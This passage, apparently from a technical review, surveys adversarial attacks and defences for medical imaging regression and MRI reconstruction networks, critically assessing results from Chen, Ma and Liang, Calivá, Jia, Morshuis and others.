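Contour error is the average distance between each predicted point and the matching point on the experts' outline. Chen and colleagues didn't state its unit, but it is probably pixels, since the network works on crops 128 pixels wide. An error of 23.04 would then be 18% of the crop's width. Converting the error to millimetres would require the original size of each crop. Overlap, which has no unit, leads to the same conclusion. It falls from 0.93 on clean images to 0.14 under attack for the standard network, but only from 0.92 to 0.83 with adversarial training on the contour.

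Adversarial training raised the clean error by 19%, from 1.69 to 2.01. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely such perturbations are, but the benefit appeared even with small ones. At a budget of 0.01, the standard network's error was 3.92, compared with 2.32 after adversarial training. At 0.2, nearly three times the training budget, the errors were 24.30 and 9.54, so the protection was weaker beyond the training budget but still present.

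Training with random noise of the same amplitude gave no protection at 0.07 and almost none at 0.01, where the error was 3.69. It didn't reduce accuracy on clean images either. Both arms trained on altered images, so the benefit of adversarial training evidently came from choosing alterations that target the network's weaknesses.

One standard network, trained on the narrowest range of shapes, had a contour error of 10.45 at a budget of 0.07, less than half the 23.04 of the network trained on the widest range. On clean images it was worse, with an error of 2.49. Its apparent robustness may simply reflect less varied outputs. It learned from outlines that differ in only three ways, so an attacker may have few wrong outlines to choose from. Its error barely rose at larger budgets, reaching 10.54 at 0.2, so it may have been near a ceiling. The network was not robust in general, because the overlap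 for its segmentation, which labels pixels one by one, fell to 0 at a budget of 0.07.

Chen and colleagues compared three training sets, each with 640,000 shapes from the same 80 patients, that differed in the variety of the shapes. Because the sets were equally large, the comparison did not test their conclusion that larger training sets may lead to more robustness. Greater variety reduced error only for small perturbations. Among the networks trained against attacks on both outputs, the one with the widest range of shapes had a lower error than the one with the narrowest at a budget of 0.01 (2.36 versus 2.81), but a higher error at 0.07 (4.77 versus 4.28). Greater variety improved clean accuracy, but that advantage had disappeared by a budget of 0.05.

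The gap between 23.04 and 4.28 is far too large to be due to chance, even with only 20 test patients, but the smaller differences in the table could be. The trial also covers only one task, and someone has to find and crop each disc first. The team didn't tailor the attack to the defence, for example by restarting it from many random points or pushing the outline in a chosen direction, so a stronger attack might raise the error above 4.28.

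Adversarial training also depends on the input being a disc. Chen and colleagues altered a CT image of a lung until the network returned almost the same outline as for a real disc. They tried to detect such images by having the network reconstruct them and checking for large errors, but this worked no better than guessing. When the network had been adversarially trained, the altered lung images contained a disc-like shape, which suggests that it had learned more robust features of discs, but it still returned disc outlines for these images. Chen and colleagues consider it infeasible to train against this kind of attack because there are far too many images that are not discs.

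### Whether protection spreads between outputs

Adversarial training on the disc network's segmentation protected its contour more than the reverse. Training against attacks on the segmentation cut the contour's error under attack from 23.04 to 6.29, while training against attacks on the contour raised the segmentation's overlap under attack only from 0 to 0.18. The networks trained on fewer shape patterns showed the same imbalance, although the segmentation's overlap reached 0.46 with the narrowest range of shapes.

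In both cases, the training loss included both outputs, so when the attack targeted the segmentation, the network also had to predict the correct contour on the perturbed image. The test shows whether perturbations aimed at one output are useful for training the other. It doesn't show that the contour prediction becomes robust without training on perturbed images.

Chen and colleagues reported the imbalance without explaining it, but the network's design suggests a reason. An attack on the segmentation works through both the encoder and the decoder, so it also exposes weaknesses in the encoder, on which the contour depends. An attack on the contour works only through the encoder and the layers that predict the outline, so it doesn't expose weaknesses in the decoder or in the shortcuts that carry fine detail to it from the encoder's early layers. The number of outputs may also matter, because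 the segmentation's 16,384 separate pixel labels give an attacker more ways to cause an error than 352 coordinates that nearly always form a smooth oval. Attaching the contour layers to the decoder would help to distinguish between these explanations, but nobody seems to have tried it.

The contour overlap under attack was 0.83 whichever output was attacked during training, but the contour error was 4.28 for one output and 6.29 for the other. Overlap depends only on the enclosed area, whereas the error compares matching points, so it rises if the points slide along the outline, even though the area hardly changes. Segmentation labels don't record which point is which, so attacks on them may not teach the network to keep each point in place. This doesn't matter when measuring a disc's area, but it could when measuring the distance between two specific points.

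Balli and colleagues ran a stricter test of transfer. In one version of their CT network, they applied adversarial training only to the confidence score and calculated the position loss only on clean images. The position still became harder to attack, particularly at budgets between 0.001 and 0.1, which they attributed to more robust features shared by both outputs. They didn't test adversarial training on the position alone, so we don't know whether their network has the same imbalance as the disc network.

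Adversarial training also made the score harder to attack. Before training, a one-step attack changed the score's class in up to 75% of images. Afterwards, it almost never succeeded at budgets below about 0.01, though it still succeeded in about 60% of images at 0.1. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest L2 perturbation that changes the result. Its success rate against the score fell from 52% to 7%, or to 13% when the model was trained on both losses.

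The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed limit on how much it can change an image, so it should defeat an undefended network nearly every time. It succeeded only 52% of the time, which suggests that the search had trouble with this network, perhaps because the team had to convert a continuous score into four artificial classes to run the attack. The 7% success rate against the defended network may therefore reflect a weak attack as well as a strong defence.

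The team found no significant loss of performance on clean images, measured by how well the network detects and locates the cylinders compared with human observers. In the disc trial, adversarial training clearly reduced performance on clean images. The tasks may explain the difference, since a plastic test object varies far less than the spines of 100 patients. The measure may also explain it, since a detection score can stay the same while the predicted positions become slightly less exact.

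### Landmarks, and the size of the training budget

Ma and Liang defended the skull X-ray network that Yao and colleagues had attacked. They trained it on 150 X-rays, tuned it on 50 and tested it on 100, all resized to 200 × 160 pixels. They set their perturbation budgets in the L2 norm. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an L2 budget of 2 spread evenly over the image changes each pixel by about 0.011, or 3 grey levels.

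They first replaced the pixel-by-pixel classification term in the training loss on the heatmaps with an overlap-based term. This change alone lowered the average landmark error at a budget of 1 from 14.3 to 8.3 mm, and raised the clean error only from 1.55 to 1.62 mm. At a budget of 2, the error was still 32.8 mm. They then added adversarial training, with fixed budgets of 1, 3 or 5 and with an adaptive budget. The errors below, in millimetres, are for a 100-step PGD attack.

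| Training | Clean | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1 | Budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, overlap loss | 1.62 | 3.38 | 8.29 | 32.82 |
| Adversarial, fixed budget 1 | 1.81 | 1.95 | 2.06 | 2.46 |
| Adversarial, fixed budget 3 | 2.11 | 2.19 | 2.27 | 2.48 |
| Adversarial, fixed budget 5 | 2.18 | 2.26 | 2.34 | 2.54 |
| Adversarial, adaptive budget | 1.77 | 1.89 | 2.04 | 2.42 |

Adversarial training with a budget of 1 reduced the error at an attack budget of 2 from 32.8 to 2.5 mm but raised the clean error by 12%. Larger training budgets raised the clean error further without improving robustness, even against the strongest attack in the table. They might help against larger perturbations, which Ma and Liang didn't test on landmarks.

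The adaptive method gives every training image its own perturbation budget, because some images tolerate more perturbation than others. Similar methods for classifiers enlarge the budget until the perturbed image crosses a class boundary. A regression model has no class boundary, so Ma and Liang used a threshold on the loss. For landmarks, they set it two standard deviations above the average loss of a well-trained model on clean images. If the loss on the attacked image stays below the threshold, the image's budget grows by a fixed step. Otherwise the new budget is the average of the old one and the size of the attack's perturbation, so it shrinks only if the attack didn't use the full budget. The same rule works for any model with a numerical loss, including one that predicts age.

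The adaptive budget beat the best fixed budget by only 0.01 to 0.06 mm, which is too little to matter on 100 X-rays without any measure of uncertainty. With the step size that Ma and Liang selected, the errors were 1.773, 1.892, 2.044 and 2.426 mm on the 50 tuning X-rays, and 1.773, 1.891, 2.044 and 2.415 mm on the 100 test X-rays. Two separate sets of images are very unlikely to agree so closely, so the tuning may have used test images, or someone may have copied the wrong numbers. This casts doubt on the small advantage of the adaptive budget, but it could not explain a drop from 32.8 to 2.5 mm with a fixed budget.

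The attack raised the training loss on the network's maps, but the coordinates come from a vote among pixels. An attack that targeted the vote, or steered chosen landmarks to new positions as Yao and colleagues did, might do more damage than these figures suggest. Ma and Liang also left out the dataset's second test set, on which earlier models had done worse.

The extra computation was moderate. One pass through the training images took 12 seconds with standard training, 50 with adversarial training on a fixed budget and 53 with an adaptive budget. On the heart scans in the same paper, where the network marks the heart pixel by pixel, the time rose from 31 to 476 seconds.

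### Fitting the training labels too closely

The length of training may also affect robustness. Deep networks often fit their training labels almost exactly, which statisticians call interpolation, and many still predict well on new data. Peng and Yang (2026) proved in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* that this good performance doesn't extend to attacked data.

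An attacker can exploit errors in the training labels. Suppose a doctor recorded a bone age of 11 years for a child whose true value is 10, and the network learned to predict exactly 11 for that X-ray. This rarely does harm on clean images, because few new X-rays are nearly identical to that one. But if an attacker can turn a new X-ray into the mislabelled one within the perturbation budget, the prediction becomes 11. The largest labelling error an attacker can exploit is likely to grow with the number of training images within that budget.

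Peng and Yang measured this effect for any method that fits every training label to within a tolerance $\tau$. Compared with the best possible method, its worst-case attacked error has an extra term of the order of

$$\int \mathbb{E}\,\max_{i:\,\|X_i-x\|\le\varepsilon}\left(|\xi_i|-\tau\right)_+^2\,dx,$$

where $\xi_i$ is the error in the label of training image $X_i$, and the subscript $+$ replaces negative values with zero. If $\tau$ is large enough to ignore nearly all labelling errors, the term becomes negligible. If $\tau$ is no larger than a fixed multiple of the typical labelling error, the attacked error stops improving with more data once $\varepsilon$ reaches about $n^{-1/d}$, for $n$ training examples with $d$ input values each. For slightly larger $\varepsilon$, extra data make it worse. In one of the team's simulations, the attacked error of an interpolating method rose from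 1.23 to 2.25 as the training set grew from 80 to 300 points, while that of a smoother method fell from 0.19 to 0.12.

They also trained a network to predict the fuel consumption of cars from weight and horsepower. Between 30 and 1,000 passes through the 300 training examples, the clean error rose by 14%, from 0.60 to 0.68, and the attacked error more than doubled, from 1.31 to 3.04. The attacked error was lowest after 20 passes and the clean error after 30. The damage was less pronounced when the network used seven features of each car instead of two.

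This last result fits the theory, in which training examples lie farther apart when the input has more dimensions. It also makes the theorem harder to apply to medical images. With the 12,611 training X-rays of the bone age challenge at 256 × 256 pixels, $n^{-1/d}$ is about 0.9999, so the budget would have to cover almost the full range from black to white. Real X-rays resemble one another far more than random points in that space do, so the effective number of dimensions must be much lower, but nobody knows by how much.

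Developers usually decide when to stop training by watching the clean error on a separate set of images. The car experiment is still a reason to watch the attacked error too, which would take little extra work. Chen and colleagues trained for 100 passes and Ma and Liang for 500. Recording both errors during such runs would show whether medical regression models deteriorate as the car model did.

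## Adversarial training when the output is an image

An MRI scanner records radio signals using coils around the patient. Each recorded value describes one spatial frequency, a pattern of stripes with a particular width and direction. A Fourier transform turns the complete set of values, called k-space, into an image. The scanner fills k-space line by line, so recording only a quarter of the lines takes about a quarter of the time (4× acceleration).

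Setting the skipped lines to zero and transforming the result gives a preliminary image with overlapping ghost copies of the anatomy. A reconstruction network uses this image to estimate what a full scan would have produced. The simplest choice is a U-Net, an encoder-decoder network like the one that Chen and colleagues used for spinal discs. More complex designs, such as MoDL and the end-to-end variational network (VarNet), alternate between a network that removes noise and ghosting and a calculation that makes the image match the recorded measurements more closely. Most researchers in this area use fastMRI, a public collection of knee and brain scans with complete k-space, and delete lines to simulate a faster scan.

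### Changes that should show in the output

Adversarial training of an age model can give a perturbed image the same label as the clean one. In MRI reconstruction, keeping the clean image as the target is right only if the perturbation is a measurement error. If the measurements differ because the patient has a small cartilage tear, the output should differ too, and a network that has learned to ignore every small change could erase the tear from the image.

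Missing measurements make the problem harder. Suppose an image has two pixels and the scanner records only their sum. The images (3, 1) and (2, 2) both give 4, so no method can tell them apart, and a network will return whatever its training images make most likely. Suppose the scanner also records one hundredth of the difference between the pixels, which is 0.02 for (3, 1) and 0 for (2, 2). A network can then get both images right, but only by turning a difference of 0.02 in the measurements into a distance of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, between the images. It therefore amplifies a measurement error of 0.02 about 70 times.

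The same goes for any reconstruction method. If it correctly recovers $x_1$ from measurements $y_1$ and $x_2$ from $y_2$, a measurement error of size $\|y_1-y_2\|$ can move its output by $\|x_1-x_2\|$. Adversarial training can remove sensitivity that accuracy doesn't require, but it can't remove this sensitivity without making at least one of the two reconstructions worse.

### Where to put the perturbation

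An attacker can change the true image before the simulated scan, the raw measurements, or the preliminary image. Raj, Bresler and Li (2020), in *Improving Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based Image Reconstruction*, argued for attacking the raw measurements. In their example, the scanner records the first of two pixels at full strength and multiplies the second by a small number $r$. Exact reconstruction divides the second measurement by $r$. If $r$ is 0.01, raising the true second pixel by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1, but adding 0.1 to the second measurement raises the output by 10. An attack on the true image would therefore miss this weakness.

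A faulty coil can also cause measurement errors that match no possible image. With 15 coils and 4× acceleration, a scanner records 3.75 values per pixel, so most combinations of values fit no image. An attacker who can only alter the true image cannot produce these errors. These arguments matter less for simulated single-coil scans, where the scanner records every sampled frequency at equal strength and any combination of values fits some image.

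The preliminary image is convenient to attack because many networks take it as input. However, an arbitrary change to its pixels can include frequencies that the scanner did not measure. With a single coil, measurement error cannot cause such a change, so this attack may reveal weaknesses that never matter in a real scan.

### A second network as the attacker

Running PGD on every training image takes a lot of computation, and a single perturbation shared by all images would be a weak attack. Raj and colleagues instead trained a second network, $G$, to produce a perturbation for each set of measurements. With $f$ as the reconstruction network and $A$ as the measurement process, the training objective is

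$$\min_f \max_G \; \mathbb{E}\left[\|f(Ax)-x\|^2 + \lambda\,\|f(Ax+G(Ax))-x\|^2\right],$$

plus a penalty if $G$ exceeds the budget. At first, only $f$ trains, on clean measurements, because perturbations aimed at an untrained network made training fail. After that, the procedure splits each batch of 128 images into four groups and updates $G$ on each group to increase the reconstruction error. It then updates $f$ on the whole batch to reduce the clean and attacked errors together.

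Raj and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits and photographs of celebrities, but not on medical images. They used 100 measurements for the 784 pixels of a digit and 1,000 for the 12,288 values of a photograph. At every attack budget, the adversarially trained networks had lower error under attack than networks trained normally or with either of two forms of regularization. The test attack used gradient steps to search for the worst perturbation of each image, so the result doesn't depend on $G$ being a good attacker.

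With one type of measurement, which recorded all components at similar strength, the defended network's advantage was about the same at every attack budget, including zero. The attack must therefore have added about as much error to the defended network as to the others, so the benefit looks more like better training in general than robustness. With measurements that recorded the components at more uneven strengths, the networks were about equally accurate on clean data and the defended network's advantage grew with the budget, as it should with a real defence.

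The paper also solves the problem exactly for a linear network and a perturbation shared by all images. In the two-pixel example with equal weight on clean and attacked error, the best network multiplies the second measurement by

$$\frac{r}{r^2+\varepsilon^2/2}$$

instead of $1/r$. For $r = 0.01$ and a budget $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, this is about 2 instead of 100. An attack of 0.1 now shifts the output by 0.2 instead of 10. But the network also returns only 2% of the second pixel's true value, even when nobody attacks. If a lesion showed only in detail that the scanner measures this weakly, the defence would erase it.

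### Training on features that disappear

Calivá, Cheng and colleagues (2020) worked on this danger directly in *Adversarial Robust Training of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models*. Their attack adds something that should appear in the output, and it succeeds if the network leaves it out.

The attack adds a random shape of 10 connected pixels to the fully sampled image at a random place near the centre. It then simulates the accelerated scan, runs the network and measures the error in the shape and a 5-pixel margin around it. It tries 11 shapes per image and keeps the one with the largest error. The team counted a shape as lost if its normalized error exceeded 0.25, because shapes had visibly disappeared at that level. For training, they added the error around the worst shape to the ordinary loss, weighted ten times as heavily as the ordinary loss.

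The team used single-coil knee scans to test a U-Net and I-RIM, a network that had won the single-coil part of a fastMRI competition. Clean error is the squared error divided by the squared brightness of the true image.

| Network and acceleration | Images with a lost shape, before | Images with a lost shape, after | Clean error, before | Clean error, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, 4× | 88.9% | 3.4% | 0.0345 | 0.0349 |
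| U-Net, 8× | 93.0% | 13.4% | 0.0493 | 0.0495 |
| I-RIM, 4× | 10.6% | 0.01% | 0.0341 | 0.0338 |
| I-RIM, 8× | 91.0% | 2.9% | 0.0444 | 0.0439 |

If the 11 tries are roughly independent, a rate of 88.9% means that the U-Net lost about 18% of ordinary random shapes, so the attack needed little searching. Training on the worst shapes solved most of the problem and barely raised the clean error. More than 99% of the shapes still noticeably changed the accelerated scan's measurements, so the scan had not destroyed the information about them.

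Training on synthetic shapes helped much less with real lesions, for which a 10-pixel blob is evidently a poor substitute. A radiologist marked cartilage lesions, bone marrow lesions, meniscus damage and cysts, and Calivá and colleagues measured the error inside the marked boxes. At 4× acceleration, training on synthetic shapes lowered I-RIM's average lesion error by less than 2% and raised the U-Net's by about 1%. At 8×, the U-Net improved on most lesion types, but I-RIM did not. Training on the marked lesions themselves lowered I-RIM's error by 9% at 4×, but it didn't make either model better at keeping the synthetic shapes.

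The team also trained a classifier to detect lesions in 64 × 64 pixel patches of the reconstructed images. At 8× acceleration, it found 60.1% of the lesion patches after ordinary U-Net reconstruction, 62.0% after training on synthetic shapes and 67.9% after training on real lesions. In the full scans, it found 78.4%. With I-RIM, training on synthetic shapes lowered the rate from 75.6% to 74.4%. In the abstract, the team claims a 4.8% reduction in missed lesions, which matches a fall from 10.3% to 9.8% for the U-Net in one of the other settings. The team found no significant difference between the classifier's results before and after training on synthetic shapes.

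The detection rate is also an unreliable measure of how well reconstruction preserves lesions. On smaller patches at 4×, the classifier found 94.5% of lesions in I-RIM's images but only 86.1% in the full scans, which can't contain fewer lesions. It also produced more false positives on I-RIM's images, so it was probably labelling more patches abnormal overall. The radiologist who inspected the reconstructions saw only slight improvements.

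### Attacking and rotating the preliminary image

Jia, Hong and colleagues applied ordinary adversarial training to MoDL in *On the Robustness of deep learning-based MRI Reconstruction to image transformations* (2022). They used 15-coil knee scans and perturbed the preliminary image with 10 PGD steps in training and 20 in testing. Their L-infinity budget was 0.03/255, which is 3% of one grey level if brightness runs from 0 to 1.

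They also transformed preliminary images by rotating them 180 degrees, cutting out a patch or pasting in a patch from another scan, and expected the network to return the full-scan image transformed in the same way. Their extended method trains on both original and transformed images. Its loss is the ordinary error plus three times the worst-case deviation from the clean prediction, much like the TRADES objective that Peng and Yang analysed. The table gives normalized squared errors derived from the changes the paper reports.

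| Training | Clean | Attacked | Transformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0013 | 0.4952 | 0.6824 |
| Adversarial | 0.0027 | 0.0052 | 0.1294 |
| Adversarial with transformations | 0.0030 | 0.0060 | 0.0205 |

Adversarial training cut the error on attacked scans by 99% but doubled the error on clean ones. Structural similarity, a score of visual likeness that is 1 for identical images, fell from 0.94 to 0.90 on clean scans. Calivá and colleagues saw a much smaller loss of accuracy on clean scans, perhaps because training on lost shapes doesn't train the network to ignore anything. Jia and colleagues didn't measure what happened to lesions, so nobody knows whether the extra error on clean scans is harmless blur or missing detail.

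The transformations are not fully realistic. Rotating the finished preliminary image turns the patient and the effects of the coils together, which can't happen in a scanner. If a patient lay the other way round, the coils would stay where they were and record different signals. The test shows that the network depends on the usual orientation of its input, and that adversarial training reduces this dependence but does not remove it. However, it provides little evidence about how the network performs when patients move.

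### Cleaning the input instead

In *Robust Physics-based Deep MRI Reconstruction Via Diffusion Purification*, Alkhouri, Liang and colleagues (2023) tried to remove the perturbation before MoDL receives the image. They used a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into realistic images in many small steps. The method adds enough random noise to the preliminary image to mask the perturbation, then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise. After each denoising step, a correction moves the image back towards the recorded measurements.

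Noise is added to make the clean and perturbed images hard to tell apart. If they differ by a distance $d$ and the added noise has standard deviation $s$, the statistical divergence between the two noisy versions is $d^2/(2s^2)$, so ten times as much noise reduces it a hundredfold. The same formula applies when $d$ is the difference that a lesion makes, so enough noise to hide the perturbation also hides a lesion of equal strength. Only the correction towards the measurements can restore the lesion, and because the measurements also contain the attacker's error, the correction may restore some of that too.

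The team added noise for 150 of the diffusion model's 500 steps. They chose this number by comparing clean images with attacked images, which a hospital facing an unknown disturbance couldn't do. The results below give the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, for 64 knee images. Higher is better, and a drop of 10 decibels means ten times the squared error.

| Method | Clean | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|
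| MoDL, ordinary training | 32.7 | 24.8 |
| MoDL, adversarial training | 32.2 | 30.4 |
| Purification, then fine-tuned MoDL | 33.6 | 33.3 |

Averaging over noisy copies, the other defence in the comparison, recovered only 1.6 decibels under attack. On brain scans under attack, purification reached 32.7 decibels and adversarial training 29.7, although purification's diffusion model had been trained only on knee scans. At 2× acceleration, where the scanner collected more data per scan than MoDL had been trained on, purification stayed near 30 decibels while the other methods fell to 21 or lower.

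However, this comparison overstates the benefit of purification. The purified version of MoDL had extra training on 3,000 purified images, and under attack it scored higher than ordinary MoDL did on clean images, so part of the gain can't come from resisting the attack. Without the extra training, purification was only slightly better than adversarial training. Reassuringly, Alkhouri and colleagues found that attacks that took the purifier into account did only slightly more damage. They gave the attack budget as 0.004 in one place and 0.002 in another, and they didn't test lesions.

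Both figures are far above the budget of Jia and colleagues, yet the attack multiplied ordinary MoDL's squared error by about 6, compared with about 380 in the earlier paper. Differences in how the teams scaled their data and where they applied the perturbation probably explain much of the gap. The same network can look fragile or fairly robust depending on the set-up, so budgets from different papers aren't directly comparable.

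### Attacks aimed at the diagnosis

Average image error can hide damage in the few pixels that matter to a radiologist. In *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations*, Morshuis, Gatidis and colleagues (2022) therefore targeted their attack at boxes marking known lesions in knee scans. They ran 10 PGD steps on the raw measurements and limited each coil's perturbation to 2.5% of the signal's L2 norm. They compared a U-Net with VarNet, using smaller versions of both because they had limited computing power.

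VarNet gave better images throughout, but similarity to the full scan fell at about the same rate for both networks as the perturbation grew. This surprised the team, because VarNet repeatedly checks its image against the measurements. When an attacker has altered those measurements, however, the checks also make the image fit the attacker's changes.

In one patient with a mild sprain of a knee ligament, a 2% perturbation at 8× acceleration made the U-Net's image resemble an acute injury and VarNet's resemble an old tear, according to a senior radiologist. Adding the same perturbation to the full scan barely changed it. These are single examples, and the team didn't measure how often such perturbations would change a diagnosis.

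Morshuis and colleagues noted that the perturbations were about as large as the thermal noise in real scans, and considered it plausible that similar noise could occur in practice. But random noise usually does far less harm than a worst-case perturbation of the same size, as in the linear age model, so the similarity in size doesn't make this likely.

Their rotation test is more worrying for everyday scanning. It rotates the image by up to 5 degrees, in steps of 0.1 degrees, before simulating the measurements, as if the patient lay at a slight angle. The rotations did less damage than adversarial noise, but one of 4.9 degrees blurred a ligament in the U-Net's image enough that a mild sprain might pass for a tear. The full scan looked almost the same after rotation. A range of angles noticeably reduced quality, so a patient's position could cause this without an attacker.

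In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (February 2026), Buğday, Saeys and Peck describe an attack that adds a structure of the attacker's choice to the reconstructed image. They drew a short white line in the middle of the network's own reconstruction, then searched for a perturbation of the measurements that would make the line appear. One term of the loss favors the line, and the other keeps the rest of the image unchanged. The attack takes 150 steps and needs no full scan for reference.

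The L-infinity budget was only one millionth, but raw fastMRI values are also tiny. On average, the perturbations changed the preliminary images by 1 to 2% and the reconstructions by 10 to 76%, depending on the network and the body part. The 76% was for the U-Net on brain scans. A thin line can't account for a change that large, so the attack must often have distorted the whole image. The team also noticed the distortions and described many of them as biologically plausible. They took a very small loss as a sign of success, but with such tiny values, the loss would be small even for a badly distorted image.

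They then tried to detect the false structures by comparing each network's image with one from total variation reconstruction, a classical method that favours smooth regions with sharp edges. If a false structure appeared only in the network's image, the two images should differ more than usual. The measures of difference overlapped almost completely for clean and attacked scans, so this check doesn't work.

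Buğday and colleagues concluded that ordinary noise could easily cause hallucinations, but they tested only deliberate perturbations, not random ones. They suggested using their attack for adversarial training but haven't tried it. Such training would complement the method of Calivá and colleagues, which trains a network to keep real features but doesn't penalise it for adding false ones in response to a measurement error.

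### Whether learned methods are more fragile

Classical methods such as total variation look for an image that fits the measurements and satisfies a simple rule written by a person. Neural networks usually produce better images in less time, but researchers disagree about whether they are more fragile.

The debate over whether reconstruction networks are less stable than classical methods began in 2020, when Antun and colleagues showed that tiny perturbations could cause severe artefacts in the networks' output. Later theoretical work supports the view that classical methods respond to small errors in a controlled way. Genzel and colleagues, however, found that networks were fairly stable and that perturbations left medically important regions largely intact. Darestani and colleagues (2021) designed separate perturbations for each method and found both networks and classical methods vulnerable.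 Buğday and colleagues, who reviewed these studies, think the literature, on balance, supports classical methods being more stable, but they see no consensus.

Part of the disagreement comes from what the attacks targeted. Like Genzel's team, Morshuis and colleagues found that attacks on the whole image had little effect on the lesions. Attacks on the lesions themselves had a much larger effect at the same noise level, so a network can withstand whole-image attacks and still be vulnerable to attacks on lesions.

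The choice of perturbation matters just as much, because a perturbation designed against a network will harm that network more than it harms total variation. Darestani's approach of attacking each method separately is therefore fairer. The detection experiment in the 2026 paper assumes that total variation doesn't hallucinate, but it doesn't include an attack on total variation.

It also matters whether a study measures change in the output or error, since a classical method that blurs fine detail may change little under attack and still be inaccurate. In the two-pixel example, a method is fragile if it recovers detail that the scanner barely measures, whether or not it learned to do so from data. Gottschling and colleagues (2025) proved more general results, which cover many kinds of algorithm and link better performance to a higher risk of hallucination. The dispute therefore seems to be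 more about how much weakly measured detail a method tries to recover than about whether it is a network. A decisive experiment would take a network and a classical method with equal error on unattacked data, attack each separately, and score both on real lesions.

### From MRI to CT

Image synthesis starts from a finished scan, so there are no raw measurements to check the output against. In *RobMedNAS*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied networks that turn an MRI scan of the head into a CT scan. They had both scans for 79 patients and kept seven of those patients for testing.

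Their adversarial training used the one-step FGSM attack. For each training image, the network trained on either the clean image or its attacked version, chosen at random with equal probability. Chen and colleagues instead averaged the errors on both versions of every image.

The team compared this with a search for network designs that resist attacks after ordinary training. Each block of the U-Net could take 450 forms, giving about $3.4 \times 10^{26}$ possible networks. The search covered 200 of them, and each was trained briefly on four patients before its error under attack was measured. One version of the search picked designs at random, and another used earlier results to choose promising ones. In the table, bone overlap is the Dice coefficient between bone in the synthetic and real CT scans, and brain error is the mean absolute error, presumably in Hounsfield units, the standard scale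 of CT brightness.

| Network | Bone overlap, clean | Bone overlap, attacked | Brain error, clean | Brain error, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard U-Net | 0.786 | 0.539 | 44 | 75 |
| Standard U-Net, adversarial training | 0.775 | 0.742 | 51 | 54 |
| Best design from random search | 0.801 | 0.678 | 47 | 63 |
| Best design from guided search | 0.782 | 0.712 | 44 | 51 |

Adversarial training protected bone best but raised the brain error on clean inputs by 16%. The guided search protected bone somewhat less but did not raise the error on clean inputs. Zhang and colleagues wrote that bone overlap on clean inputs was 0.03 higher with the guided search than with adversarial training, but the figures they reported differ by only 0.007.

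The search results are probably too optimistic. The team ran each search 15 times, fully trained the 15 winning designs and reported the one that best resisted attacks on the seven test patients. That design will look better on those patients than it would on new ones. The standard U-Net was not selected from 15 candidates in this way.

The search also takes a lot of computation. The paper criticises adversarial training because a one-step attack roughly doubles the computation, and slower convergence increases it further. One search processes about as many patient scans as a standard U-Net training run of maximum length, so fifteen searches and fifteen final runs are equivalent to nearly 30 such runs.

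The team trained, searched and tested with FGSM alone. FGSM takes a single step using the gradient at the clean image, and if the loss curves sharply nearby, that step may miss a much worse perturbation within the same budget. Training or searching against FGSM can therefore favour networks that resist FGSM but not PGD. The team acknowledged that stronger attacks might do more damage. The guided search's best design also performed well under strong random noise, which suggests that at least some of its robustness is real.

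## Training with random noise and altered images

Adding random noise to the training images takes almost no computation compared with running an attack at every update, and developers routinely rotate, shift and brighten their images anyway to get more out of a small dataset. Both methods reduce a model's average response to the changes used in training, but an attacker looks for the worst change.

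### What random noise adds to the loss

Suppose a trainer alters an image at random, producing $\tilde x$, and keeps the label $y$. With squared error, the average loss over many altered copies splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,(f(\tilde x)-y)^2 = \left(\mathbb{E} f(\tilde x)-y\right)^2 + \operatorname{Var} f(\tilde x).$$

The first part is the squared error of the average prediction. The second is the variance of the predictions across copies, so training pushes the model to predict similar values for all of them. This holds for noise, rotation or any other random change that leaves the label correct.

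For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ in each pixel, expanding $f$ around the clean image gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,(f(\tilde x)-y)^2 \approx (f(x)-y)^2 + s^2\|\nabla f(x)\|^2 + s^2\,(f(x)-y)\operatorname{tr}H,$$

where $\operatorname{tr}H$, the sum of the second derivatives, measures how $f$ curves. In a well-fitted model the residuals are small and roughly as often positive as negative, so the last term mostly cancels over the training set. That leaves the clean loss plus the noise variance times the squared length of the gradient. A linear model has no curvature, and for it noise training is exactly ridge regression with $\lambda = s^2$.

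Adversarial training with an L2 budget $\varepsilon$ adds $\varepsilon^2\|\nabla f\|^2$ and a further term that grows with the residual. Random noise gives the same squared-gradient penalty when $s = \varepsilon$, but $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel, while $\varepsilon$ is the L2 size of the whole perturbation. In a 128 × 128 image, the noise has a total L2 size of about $128s$, so it must be 128 times as large as the attack to match this penalty. If the noise and the attack have the same total size, the noise penalty is 16,384 times smaller.

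### Noise in image reconstruction

Noise should therefore be a poor defence for a model that returns one number. In *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023) found a task where jittering, their name for adding Gaussian noise to the measurements during training, works as well as adversarial training.

They trained U-Nets to remove noise from photographs, to sharpen blurred photographs and to reconstruct single-coil knee MRI scans at 4× acceleration. For MRI, the attack perturbed the measurements by up to 3% of the signal's energy, or about 17% of its L2 norm. In noise removal, jittering matched adversarial training under attack and had lower error without an attack. In sharpening and MRI, jittering made the networks considerably more robust than ordinary training did, but less robust than adversarial training did.

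The theory behind the noise-removal result is simple for a linear network. Suppose the true signal has energy 1 and the measurement noise that the network cannot filter out has energy 0.16. Without an attack, the best network multiplies its input by $1/1.16$, or 0.86. Against an attack with energy 0.1, the best factor falls to 0.76, and the clean error rises by 9%. Training with added noise of energy $j$ gives a factor of $1/(1.16+j)$, so $j \approx 0.16$ produces the same network as adversarial training.

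An MRI scanner measures some components of the image much more weakly than others. For a component measured at strength $r$, jittering leads to a multiplier of the form $r/(r^2+c)$, where $c$ grows with the noise. Adversarial training gave a multiplier of the same form in the two-pixel example, where one perturbation served for all images. When the attacker can tailor the perturbation to each image, the best multipliers are slightly different, and jittering can't reproduce them unless the scanner measures every component equally well. (For this general case Krainovic and colleagues have a conjecture that agrees with their simulations, but no proof.)

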